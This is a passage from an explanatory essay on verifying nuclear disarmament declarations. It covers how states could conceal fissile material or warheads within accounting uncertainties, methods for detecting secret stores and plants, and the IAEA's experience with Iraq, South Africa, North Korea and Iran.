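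The one-fifth figure depends on how much risk the state will take. A state willing to accept an 84 per cent chance of escaping detection could hide 1 tonne. Inspectors could also choose to object to any declaration more than 1 tonne below their estimate. A state hiding 1 tonne would then escape only half the time, but inspectors would wrongly accuse 16 per cent of honest states, compared with 2.5 per cent under the original rule.

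One of the three caveats that the National Academies attach to the example concerns bias, an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose the inspectors' methods make the stock look 1 tonne too small on average. A state that hid 1 tonne would then look perfectly honest and escape detection 97.5 per cent of the time. If the methods made the stock look 1 tonne too large, an honest state would fail 16 per cent of the time. Taking more measurements with the same methods would not reduce the bias. A bias of this size is realistic, since the American waste figures have moved by several tonnes.

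A state has to decide how much to hide without knowing the margin of error, which depends on how the inspection goes. If a state hid 1 tonne expecting a margin of ±2 tonnes, and so an 84 per cent chance of escaping detection, its chance would be only 50 per cent if the inspectors managed ±1 tonne. The margin could also shrink later, for instance if inspectors gained permission to sample the graphite in old reactors.

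The conclusion inspectors should draw from the check also depends on how likely they thought an omission was beforehand. A declaration that omits 2 tonnes fails the check 50 per cent of the time and an honest one fails 2.5 per cent of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds of such an omission by twenty. If the inspectors had put the chance of an omission at 1 in 100, a failure raises it to 17 per cent, so the declaration is still more likely to be honest. If they had started at 1 in 5, it rises to 83 per cent. Passing the check is weaker evidence, and lowers a chance of 1 in 5 only to about 1 in 9.

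### What each country could conceal

In 2005, the National Academies applied this reasoning to the nuclear-armed states and judged that even the most thorough examination of records and stocks would leave an uncertainty of at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for HEU. In total, this came to about 2,000 significant quantities for Russia, about 1,400 for the United States, 60 for France, 50 for Britain and 40 for China.

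A state could confidently hide about a fifth of these amounts, but an experienced state can make more than one weapon from a significant quantity. The National Academies concluded that Russia and the United States could each conceal enough material for several hundred weapons, and Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen. Pakistan, Israel and India could conceal enough for one or two at most. These judgements assume that inspectors have only statistical evidence. An informant or the discovery of a forged record could expose a much smaller stock.

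The estimates behind these figures are now more than twenty years old. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) and the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describe the stocks at around the beginning of 2025. They make it possible to redo the plutonium column:

| Country | Plutonium (tonnes) | 2% of it, in significant quantities | Same figure in 2005 | Warheads from one-fifth of the 2%, at 4 kg each |
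|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 128 | 320 | 400 | 128 |
| United States | 87.8 | 220 | 250 | 88 |
| France | 6 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Britain | 3.2 | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

The Russian and American figures include plutonium that the two governments set aside as no longer available for weapons, because inspectors would have to account for that too. Russia has 88 tonnes available for weapons, 25 tonnes from weapons it no longer needed, and 15 tonnes under an agreement with the United States that forbids their use in weapons. SIPRI reports that a Russian law of October 2025 may have renounced the pledge covering the 25 tonnes. The British figure covers only plutonium still available for weapons. Using the 7.6 tonnes that Britain declared in 1998 would give 19 significant quantities, almost the same as in 2005.

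HEU is harder to update by country. VOA News' *US Releases Uranium Inventory Information* (2016) gives an official American total of 585.6 tonnes for September 2013. Four per cent of this is about 23 tonnes, or 940 significant quantities at the National Academies' rate of 25 kilograms of HEU each. The Academies' own figure was 1,100. For Britain, four per cent of the declared 21.9 tonnes is 35 significant quantities, compared with the Academies' 40.

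Only a rough figure is possible for Russia. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates the world's HEU at 1,240 tonnes. Subtracting the American total leaves about 650 tonnes, most of it presumably Russian, and 4 per cent of that is slightly more than 1,000 significant quantities. The 2005 figure for Russia was 1,700 significant quantities.

Adding the two materials gives about 1,200 significant quantities for the United States and 1,300 for Russia. One-fifth of each is around 250, which is still enough for several hundred weapons. The British total is 43, not far below the earlier 50. So the 2005 judgement still holds for these three countries, with somewhat lower numbers, and the new plutonium estimates give no reason to change it for France or China. But it slightly overstates a cheating state's chance of escaping detection, because a state that hid a fifth of the margin in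 both materials would have to pass two checks. If the errors in the checks were independent, its chance of passing both would be about 89 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for one.

In other respects, the table makes the accounting look more accurate than it is. Errors build up over the whole history of production and remain after material is used up. Two per cent of today's American plutonium is 1.8 tonnes, less than the 2.4-tonne gap the government has found.

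The 2 per cent figure also applies only after inspectors have gone through the records and measured the stocks. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*, official data exist only for American and British weapon material, and outside experts have estimated the rest, often with large uncertainties. SIPRI puts Russia's plutonium for weapons at 88 tonnes, plus or minus 8 (9 per cent), and Pakistan's at 0.62 tonnes, plus or minus 0.21 (about a third). Those 0.21 tonnes are 26 significant quantities, far more than the one or two weapons that Pakistan could hide from inspectors with full access. SIPRI's estimate for Israel depends on how much of its reactor's time went into making tritium. If none of it did, the plutonium stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms.

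### The secret mass of plutonium in a warhead

All these calculations assume that inspectors can measure whatever the state declares. They can weigh plutonium in a can, but normally not the plutonium inside a warhead, because governments treat that amount as highly classified.

The National Academies show how a state could exploit this. It declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons, which implies 5 kilograms per weapon. The inspectors are certain that it never had more than 500 kilograms. But if each weapon really contains 4 kilograms, the 100 weapons account for only 400, and the other 100 kilograms are enough for 25 undeclared weapons. In general, if *P* is the total plutonium, *n* the number of declared weapons and *m* the true mass in each one, then

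hidden weapons = *P*/*m* − *n*

With 500 kilograms and 100 declared weapons, this gives:

| True mass per weapon | Hidden weapons |
|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0 |
| 4.5 kg | 11 |
| 4 kg | 25 |
| 3 kg | 66 |
| 2.5 kg | 100 |

The National Academies say the amount might vary by a factor of two or more between designs, so inspectors who know nothing about the design could not rule out any of these rows.

A state with 1,000 declared warheads and 150 more in a tunnel could hide the 150 the same way. If every warhead contains 4 kilograms, the total is 4,600 kilograms. The state declares all of it but claims that it is in the 1,000 declared warheads, at 4.6 kilograms each. The declared production history and total are both true, so the material balance has no gap. Unlike a state that hides material within the margin of error, this one takes no statistical risk, and more accurate measurements of its reactors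 would not expose the hidden warheads.

The zero-knowledge test doesn't help here either, because the reference warhead also contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and all 1,000 declared warheads match it. The test hides the plutonium mass from the inspectors, who need that figure to check the material balance.

Göttsche cites an assessment by Pavel Podvig and Ryan Snyder that in 2019 about 7 per cent of the world's 530 tonnes of separated plutonium, or 37 tonnes, was in weapons, along with about 15 per cent of the 1,200 tonnes of HEU. If owners overstated the contents of their warheads as much as in the example, a fifth of the 37 tonnes of plutonium, or 7.4 tonnes, would be elsewhere. This is three times the American inventory difference.

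### Ways to check the mass

The most direct remedy is for a state to declare how much fissile material each type of weapon contains and let inspectors check a few weapons chosen at random. The National Academies thought that existing techniques could be adapted to do this without revealing other design details, but doubted that governments would agree to it. A state might more readily accept a test that showed only that each weapon had at least a certain amount. In the 500-kilogram example, a minimum of 3 kilograms would limit the hidden stock to 66 weapons, and a minimum of 4 kilograms to 25. A higher minimum tightens the limit but reveals more about the actual amount in each weapon.

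States could also exchange the masses in sealed form and open them later by mutual agreement, when arsenals were small enough for accurate accounts to matter more. But the state with the tunnel could seal the false figure of 4.6 kilograms, so inspectors would still need something physical to compare it with.

Dismantlement can provide this. If the state in the National Academies' example takes apart 50 weapons of one type and hands over 250 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can be reasonably confident that the other 50 contain the remaining 250. If the weapons held only 4 kilograms each, the first 50 would yield only 200 kilograms. The state could make up the difference by taking apart 12 or 13 of its 25 hidden weapons. To hide the shortfall until it had dismantled every declared weapon, it would have to take apart all 25.

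This method works only if the total of 500 kilograms is correct. A state that had also concealed some of its production could use that material to make up the shortfall and keep its hidden weapons. The method also reveals the average mass, though by then the state no longer has half of those weapons.

Göttsche describes a broader version of this idea, called deferred verification. A state declares all its fissile material and divides it into an open part, which inspectors may check, and a closed part, which they may not. The closed part includes all the material in warheads. Inspectors measure material only when it leaves the closed part, in a form that no longer reveals anything about a weapon, so nobody has to authenticate a warhead. But inspectors must wait a long time, until the closed part is empty, to compare the whole declaration with measured material, and the state could keep weapons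 hidden until then.

Uncertainty in the material accounts would matter more as arsenals shrank. The plutonium missing from the American accounts is enough for 600 warheads, which is about a sixth of the American stockpile in 2023 but would be twice an arsenal of 300. Göttsche expects the uncertainty to be about as large as the declared arsenal once the United States has fewer than a thousand warheads.

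Less material could stay hidden in a smaller programme. For North Korea, Göttsche uses very rough estimates of 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of HEU. If these could be off by 10 and 20 per cent respectively, the uncertainty is around seven warheads. He accepts that inspectors will usually be unable to rule out one or a few undeclared warheads this way, and thinks they should aim to show that no militarily significant number is missing.

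## How could hidden warheads or secret production be found?

Inspectors who find a gap in a state's material accounts still don't know where to look for the missing material. To find a hidden store or plant, they depend on satellites, samples of air and dust, and people who know about it. A plant is much easier to find, because making new plutonium or HEU requires a supply of uranium, a source of energy and hundreds of workers, any of which may attract attention. Existing warheads can sit in a building for years with hardly any outward sign.

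### Looking for a store

States normally keep warheads in purpose-built bunkers, which analysts can easily recognise in satellite photographs. But a house-sized building can hold hundreds of warheads, so the National Academies expect a cheating state to hide them somewhere like a warehouse in an industrial complex, with little traffic and no obvious guards.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays, but detectors can pick these up only within about 100 metres, and shielding can easily block them. A detector with that range covers about 0.03 square kilometres, so searching a country of a million square kilometres, roughly the size of Egypt, would take more than 30 million measurements, even if the state had shielded nothing. Intercepted messages might reveal a hidden store, but a store needs few people, and they would have little to communicate about. The National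 Academies conclude that satellites and other remote sensors would probably miss a hidden store.

Carlson (2018), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, suggests in *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons and Providing Assurance against Breakout* looking for everything else a state would have to conceal along with its warheads, including missiles or aircraft, guards, maintenance crews and a chain of command. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, agrees about ballistic missiles, which soon lose their military value without tests and exercises that outsiders can observe. But he notes that an air force could adapt ordinary bombers or fighters with little warning, and that even civilian aircraft or ships could deliver a bomb. Carlson's approach is therefore more promising against a state that wants its hidden weapons ready to launch than against one that keeps a few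 dozen bombs in reserve.

### Looking for a plant

For secret production, the National Academies consider a programme that makes ten significant quantities a year:

| | Plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 80 kg | 250 kg |
| Main plant | A large reactor | About 10,000 centrifuges on 10,000 square metres |
| Energy | 250 megawatts of heat | 300 kilowatts of electricity |
| Comparable to | The heat output of a small city | A large commercial or industrial building |

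A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so making 80 kilograms in a year takes 80,000 megawatt-days. That is 219 megawatts if the reactor runs every day, or about 250 if it sometimes stops. The operators have to release this heat into the air or water, where infrared satellites can detect it. The United States observed steam from the cooling tower of North Korea's small reactor, which confirmed that the reactor had started in 1986.

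The centrifuge plant uses about 800 times less energy and needs no cooling tower or river. A state that wanted only one significant quantity a year could use a plant a tenth the size, with about 1,000 machines in a building the size of a small supermarket. Gaseous diffusion plants are enormous and easy to spot, so a state that had centrifuges would be unlikely to build one.

Reprocessing is the easiest part of plutonium production to hide. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes a design for converting an existing industrial plant, such as a winery or dairy, in four to six months. The converted plant could separate a significant quantity of plutonium from power-reactor fuel every week. Its workers might receive high radiation doses, but in satellite images it would look like any other industrial building. It would still need spent fuel. Unless a state already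 had spent fuel that was not under inspection, it would have to divert some that was, import it or build a secret reactor.

Either kind of programme would also need 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Satellites can identify mines and mills, and the National Academies suggest that states declare their mines and let inspectors visit a random sample in areas with uranium ore. This would make secret production harder for a state starting without uranium, but a state with a large uninspected stock would not need a new mine.

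Software can now help sort satellite images. *Aperture* (2026) reports tests in which 800 known industrial sites in India, the United States and China, including 74 nuclear power plants, were to be sorted into six classes. The macro-F1 score, which is lowered by both missed sites and wrong labels and gives every class equal weight, reached about 72 per cent for Indian sites and 78 per cent for American ones. But these were openly acknowledged sites, and a nuclear power plant is much easier to recognise than a centrifuge hall.

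Secret plants are also rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a program detected 90 per cent of secret plants and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary buildings. In a country with one secret plant and 100,000 industrial buildings, it would probably flag the secret plant, along with about 1,000 ordinary buildings. Analysts could use the list of flagged buildings to decide where to look more closely, but they could not use it to justify an inspection.

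### Traces in dust and air

Inspectors who reach a suspect building have a good chance of finding out what it was for. Enrichment and reprocessing release tiny particles that settle on walls and equipment. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with filter paper and send the samples to a laboratory, where a mass spectrometer measures the isotopes. The results can show whether anyone enriched uranium there and whether the enrichment exceeded a given level. For plutonium, they can show how long the fuel had been in a reactor and when the plutonium was separated from it. The National Academies think such samples would be highly likely to expose any significant secret enrichment or reprocessing at the site.

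Finding an unknown site from a distance is much harder. The best clue to reprocessing is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when workers dissolve spent fuel. It hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it. In a 1999 study for the IAEA, experts used emissions from Sellafield, a large British plant, to estimate those of a small secret one. They calculated that a sampler could detect the gas more than 100 kilometres downwind in stable weather. They also concluded that 26 stations across a million square kilometres of the Middle East would probably detect a plant in the parts where a state could plausibly build one.

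Later work is less encouraging about fixed stations. Decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85 in the atmosphere that the gas from a small plant soon disappears into the background. Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, judges that a fixed network dense enough to work would be prohibitively expensive. He proposes collecting air at random places instead, perhaps with drones.

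Schoeppner calculates that about 50 samples a day would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting significant reprocessing in an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China. The chance falls to about 50 per cent for a plant that separates only one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. Extra samples reduce the chance of a miss in the same way as extra rounds of a warhead test. If 50 samples a day leave a 50 per cent chance of missing the plant, 150 a day leave a chance of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. This is close to Schoeppner's result that about 150 samples a day would give a 90 per cent chance of detection.

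False alarms would add to the work. In his Middle East simulations, Schoeppner counts a reading as suspicious if it is more than two standard deviations above the background. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of clean samples would exceed that threshold. He expects the region to need 50 to 100 samples a day, which would produce one or two false alarms a day.

The number of samples could fall to about ten a day if the plants at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France stopped reprocessing and the background decayed. Sellafield stopped in 2022, but La Hague is still operating. A state could also try to trap its krypton before it escaped. Laboratory methods have captured at least 99 per cent, though Schoeppner found no system that had worked outside a laboratory.

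Centrifuge plants release far less. The 1999 study estimated that a plant making 25 kilograms of HEU a year would emit between 0.01 and 1 gram of HEU. Even at 1 gram, 26 stations would cover only a tiny fraction of the same Middle Eastern area. Ordinary soil also contains uranium, so laboratories have to find particles with an unnatural mix of isotopes.

*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released* (Kemp, 2008) suggests looking for the conversion plants that supply centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride. Leaked gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles of uranyl fluoride, a compound specific to uranium processing. In a 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp imagined placing cheap, solar-powered detectors around a country and using weather data to trace the particles back to a few buildings. He acknowledged that the detectors would have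 to be far more sensitive than existing ones.

In a wider review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp (2016) found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear programmes from traces in the environment. He concluded that because states could take simple countermeasures, long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

None of this sampling would help inspectors find the tunnel with 150 finished warheads, because no one is dissolving fuel or enriching uranium there.

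### People who know

Someone who has seen a hidden store of warheads can reveal its location however well the state has shielded it. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find such a store, and expect them to be much more useful for finding secret production, because production requires more people. South Africa's secret weapons programme employed about 1,000 people in all, though never more than 300 at once, and thousands more worked in mining and enrichment. An experienced state could manage with fewer, but would still need several hundred.

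A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each person has the same small chance of revealing the secret in any one year, independently of the others:

| Yearly chance that one person reveals it | 10 people look after a store for 10 years | 300 people run a production programme for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% |

These chances are invented. The real contrast is greater because a government would choose its most loyal people for the smaller group. A leak also has to reach someone who believes it and can act on it.

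The physicist Joseph Rotblat and others proposed making leaks more likely through "societal verification". A treaty would require each state to criminalize taking part in a violation, oblige its citizens to report violations to an international body, and protect those who do. Inspectors can also request confidential interviews with people likely to know something, as the IAEA already does.

Fetter supports such laws but warns against relying on them. They would work best in open democracies, which he also considers less likely to cheat. In 1996, he thought it unwise to rely heavily on citizen reporting in Russia, China, India or Israel until their governments became more transparent. Even in the United States, officials had kept illegal activities secret for years by restricting who knew about them. But Iraq and North Korea both had high-level defectors despite the danger. Fetter regards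 such defections as luck, which inspectors can't plan for.

People can also expose a programme by accident. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the IAEA's evidence against Iran included a dissertation and a journal article describing experiments that Iran had not declared.

### Asking to look inside

A tip, a satellite image or an unusual air sample is rarely proof. Its main use is to justify a challenge inspection, which lets inspectors visit a site that the state has not declared. Treaties differ in how easily one can happen:

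- Under the Additional Protocol, a supplement to IAEA safeguards agreements, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice and explain its reasons.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless enough members of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it.
- Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve it.

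A country that asks for an inspection may not want to reveal how it learned about the site. The National Academies think it could usually find supporting evidence in commercial satellite images, or share the secret evidence privately with other governments. Another difficulty, according to Fetter, is that only a few countries have the best intelligence, and others may suspect them of using it for their own purposes.

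The inspected state also has secrets to protect, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets it remove papers, cover equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. Fetter thinks inspectors could still detect enrichment or reprocessing under these limits, because the particles these processes release are so hard to clean away. A store of warheads would be easier to hide, because a crew could drive some or all of them away in ordinary vans within 24 hours, whereas the owner of a centrifuge plant would have to move thousands of machines and remove microscopic traces from the building.

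A state may refuse an inspection. The National Academies argue that if the case for the inspection was serious, other countries would take a refusal as an admission of guilt. Kemp similarly told MIT News that they would probably presume the worst.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation if honest states often refuse too. Suppose 90 per cent of guilty states would refuse an inspection, and 10 per cent of innocent ones would do so to protect military secrets. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by nine. If the inspectors had put the chance of a violation at 1 in 10, it would rise to 1 in 2, which is alarming but well short of proof. Fetter advises holding challenge inspections often, even where nobody suspects anything. This would make a refusal stronger evidence, because innocent states would be used to accepting inspections.

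Fetter also warns that inspections can help a cheating state. After a few fruitless visits, the state could claim to be the innocent victim of an unfair campaign. It could also plant false clues to lead inspectors to harmless sites. Inspectors could search only a small share of the places where warheads might be.

### How good is the American record?

The National Academies base much of their confidence on history. In every known case, they write, the United States learned of a foreign nuclear weapons programme relatively early, and well before the country had a weapon. It was less successful at judging how far a programme had got:

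| Country | Found early | Missed or misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The plants that made its first weapon material, by 1948 | The first test, in 1949, came sooner than most analysts expected |
| China | All the major production plants, before they started | Analysts underestimated the Lanzhou enrichment plant and expected it to start too late |
| India | The plants that supported its weapons work | The 1974 test came as a surprise |
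| Iraq | Key facilities, by the 1991 Gulf War | The programme was larger than analysts had believed |

The last column matters most for checking a declaration, because a country's weapons programme can be known while the size of its stockpile remains uncertain. The United States has known about Moscow's programme since the 1940s, yet in 2005 the National Academies put the uncertainty about Russia's stockpile at the equivalent of several thousand weapons. Fetter adds that American intelligence was much better at finding production plants than at finding where weapons were designed and built. It could not identify specific sites for this work in Iraq, South Africa or North Korea.

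The perfect record in finding programmes is also less impressive than it sounds, because a programme that nobody ever discovered could not be on the list. But this only partly explains the record. Four of the programmes would be on the list even if American intelligence had missed them, because the Soviet Union, China and India tested weapons and South Africa announced that it had built some. American intelligence had noticed or suspected all four beforehand.

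The sample is also small, since the National Academies name only sixteen countries. Even if the United States typically missed one programme in six, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of noticing all sixteen.

Cases that came to light after the 2005 study give mixed evidence on whether secret facilities can be found. Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 that Syria had not declared, which suggests that reactors are indeed hard to hide. But according to an article on the website of Decision Sciences, a detector company, a large North Korean centrifuge plant stayed hidden until the government showed it to a visiting Stanford professor in 2010. American officials had already been accusing North Korea of enriching uranium since 2002.

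The National Academies consider it very unlikely that a state making detailed declarations and admitting inspectors could build a complete secret production programme without eventually being discovered. A state that already had hidden plutonium or HEU would be much more likely to assemble new weapons without being caught. The Academies see a good chance that some combination of intelligence, records and material accounting would reveal warheads hidden from the start, but accept that doubts could last for decades.

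They expect confidence in a declaration to grow as years of monitoring pass without a detected violation. Fetter is more doubtful, because a well-hidden store may be no easier to find in its tenth year than in its first. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a hidden store exists. If they would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year, ten years without a discovery should lower their estimate to 13 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, their estimate should stay at almost 20 per cent. Inspectors cannot directly measure their chance of finding a store, because it depends on how well the state has hidden its warheads and how loyal its guards are.

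## What happened when inspectors had to verify complete declarations?

Inspectors have never checked a full declaration from a state that meant to keep its nuclear weapons. Most of their experience comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which requires every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to open all its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state bound by this requirement signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and submits an initial declaration, and the IAEA has to decide whether to believe the declaration.

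For the first twenty years, inspectors concentrated on the correctness of declarations. They visited declared plants and confirmed that the declared material was there, but did not search the rest of the country for undeclared material. They changed their approach after what they found in Iraq.

### Iraq in 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors access to any site. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, included no enrichment programme. In June, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutrons, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. In early July, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly.

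The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, condemned Iraq that month for failing to declare nuclear material, and noted further failures in September. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. On both occasions, Iraq corrected its account only when outsiders had, or were about to get, evidence that contradicted it.

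### South Africa's six weapons

In the 1980s, South Africa built six gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of HEU into another. It began dismantling them in July 1990 and joined the NPT a year later. In September 1991, the IAEA's Board asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of the country's inventory. President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly disclose the weapons until March 1993. According to the National Academies, South Africa gave the IAEA a full history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant site and interview former staff.

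Technicians had already recast the HEU from the weapons into standard shapes. Inspectors therefore had no warheads to authenticate, but they could measure all of the HEU without learning design secrets. They easily confirmed that the declared amount was in storage. To check whether there had been more HEU, they used the enrichment plant's old production records to recalculate its output for every day it had run, and balanced all the uranium-235 that had gone in against what had come out.

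Two published figures for the result seem to contradict each other. The National Academies write that the HEU the plant could have made agreed with the declaration to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared stock. Göttsche gives an uncertainty of 526 kilograms, roughly as large as the whole stock.

The larger figure comes from South Africa's own calculations. The country had only limited knowledge of how much uranium-235 remained in its tails, so it could not say precisely how much had gone into the HEU. The plant had left 370 tonnes of tails, so an error of only 0.14 percentage points in their average uranium-235 content would amount to 526 kilograms. Such an error is easy to make if nobody has measured the tails carefully. The figure is an estimate of how wrong the total could have been, and the gap that South Africa actually found between its expected and measured stocks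 was less than a fifth as large.

The 25 kilograms is the discrepancy that remained after the IAEA corrected the official accounts. Its calculations from the daily records indicated that the tails contained substantially more uranium-235 than those accounts showed, and measurements of some samples confirmed this. Accounts that understate the uranium-235 in the tails overstate how much HEU the plant should have made, so an honest state appears to be hiding some.

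| Amount | What it describes | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 526 kg | Possible error, given what South Africa knew about its tails | 21 |
| Under 105 kg | Gap between expected and measured stock, according to South Africa | About 4 at most |
| Under 25 kg | Margin after the IAEA's recalculation | 1 at most |

This is the most likely way to reconcile the figures, though neither source mentions the other's figure. To get a margin of 25 kilograms from the tails alone, inspectors would have had to know the tails' average uranium-235 content to within 0.007 percentage points. They could hardly have learned that from a few samples, so the smaller margin probably depends mainly on the daily records, and on those records being genuine.

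In 1993 the IAEA found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but Göttsche notes that the agency could not strictly exclude extra production. The National Academies, drawing on a 1995 IAEA article, write that the agency decided against measuring all 600 or so cylinders of tails because the added confidence would not justify the cost. According to Göttsche, inspectors later spent several years fully measuring the various forms of waste, and only then stated that they had accounted for all the HEU.

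### North Korea's 84 grams

North Korea's initial declaration, in 1992, described a single reprocessing campaign. The operators at Yongbyon said they had dissolved some damaged fuel rods in 1990 and extracted 84 grams of plutonium. They said the other rods from the first load were still in the reactor. Göttsche reports that plutonium-240 made up 2.4 per cent of the plutonium they presented, but only about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the reprocessing waste.

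If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel, the two shares should have matched. The waste therefore had to include some from other fuel, with a lower share of plutonium-240. A simplified calculation shows why this could prove an omission without revealing its size. Suppose there was one hidden batch with a plutonium-240 share of *s* per cent, and that each batch left plutonium in the waste in proportion to its size. Then

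hidden plutonium = 84 g × (2.4 − 2.25) / (2.25 − *s*)

| Plutonium-240 in the hidden batch | Size of the hidden batch |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 50 g |
| 2.2% | 250 g |
| 2.24% | 1.3 kg |
| 2.249% | 12.6 kg |

The scenario in every row would produce the same waste sample, and the last two rows differ by far less than the uncertainty in a figure of "about 2.25". The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, so it must have relied on more than this ratio. The agency could not tell whether the extra plutonium came from the same reactor, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both.

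Satellite images from a member state showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold more waste. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to take samples there, and the Board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused. On 1 April, the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material, and referred the matter to the Security Council. The IAEA never managed to reconstruct the full production history.

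### May the IAEA look for what a state has not declared?

All three cases depended on whether the IAEA had the authority to look beyond a state's declaration. INFCIRC/153, the early-1970s model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that they are applied. During the negotiations, one government proposed that inspections should concern "solely" the material that a state had reported, but the other negotiators rejected the proposal.

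Between 1991 and 1993, the Board repeatedly confirmed that the IAEA had to verify completeness as well as correctness. A few states have challenged this in recent years, pointing out that the Board's decisions concerned particular countries and that some were only a chairman's summary of the discussion. Defenders of the IAEA reply that those countries' agreements are essentially the same as everyone else's, and that the Board often makes serious decisions through such summaries.

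Another dispute is over the word "peaceful". Read literally, it would let a state leave out material by using it in a weapons programme, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty. The negotiators included the word to allow for military uses that do not involve explosives, such as fuel for submarines.

Some critics accept that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared activity but argue that it may not go looking for them. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, answered this in 1995 with the joke about the man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. If the critics were right, a state that had accepted only the basic agreement could block any inquiry into hidden material.

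The text and the negotiating history support the IAEA's position. In practice, however, the basic agreement gave it few ways to use its authority. It could ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but when North Korea refused one, the Board could only report the refusal to the Security Council.

At the end of 1993, the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. Under its existing authority, it began to assess whether a state's nuclear activities made sense as a whole, instead of judging each plant separately. The IAEA needed new powers for other measures, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts this supplement has to report more about its nuclear industry and routinely give inspectors access to more places. Critics ask why the protocol was necessary if the IAEA could already verify completeness. The usual answer is that it added tools,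 and that the Board had demanded completeness years before anyone drafted the protocol.

In a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. Göttsche explains that the agency must first evaluate all the information it has about the state and address every anomaly and inconsistency it has found. In a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency reports only on declared material.

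The broader conclusion is a judgement based on a search that found nothing, so it depends on how good the search was. Blix acknowledged that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. Göttsche considers inspectors' knowledge of a state's past a particular weakness, since states have no legal obligation to provide details of it. He argues that a more systematic study of a state's history could reveal inconsistencies sooner.

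### Proving that Iraq had nothing left

Inspectors in Iraq faced the opposite problem from 1991 when they returned in late 2002, after nearly four years away, to find out whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They found no sign that it had. The IAEA told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative, even with the exceptional powers the Council had given it, but that it could say with a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not resumed the programme. A US-led coalition invaded anyway in March 2003. Searches after the invasion confirmed the IAEA's conclusion.

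Iraq's earlier lies made a true statement hard to believe. Suppose a government had put the chance of a revived nuclear programme at 60 per cent because of Iraq's record, and thought inspectors had an even chance of finding the programme if it existed. A fruitless search would lower the government's estimate only to 43 per cent.

### Iran before and after June 2025

Intelligence, an opposition group's revelations and samples exposed Iran's undeclared work. In November 2003, the Board noted with "the gravest concern" that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. Inspectors had also found particles of HEU at an Iranian centrifuge plant. Such particles can show that HEU touched a surface, but not who made the HEU. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported equipment, and the IAEA later found this plausible for most of them.

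A later dispute concerned four other sites that Iran had not declared. Samples from some of them contained particles of processed uranium. In 2021, according to Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board that questions about the sites were still unresolved after about two years.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. According to what the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) presents as the text of a later IAEA report, the reason was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

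The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that inspectors have still never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels, but nobody has confirmed its exact location. Inspectors therefore cannot check whether the declared plant exists, what it contains or what condition it is in.

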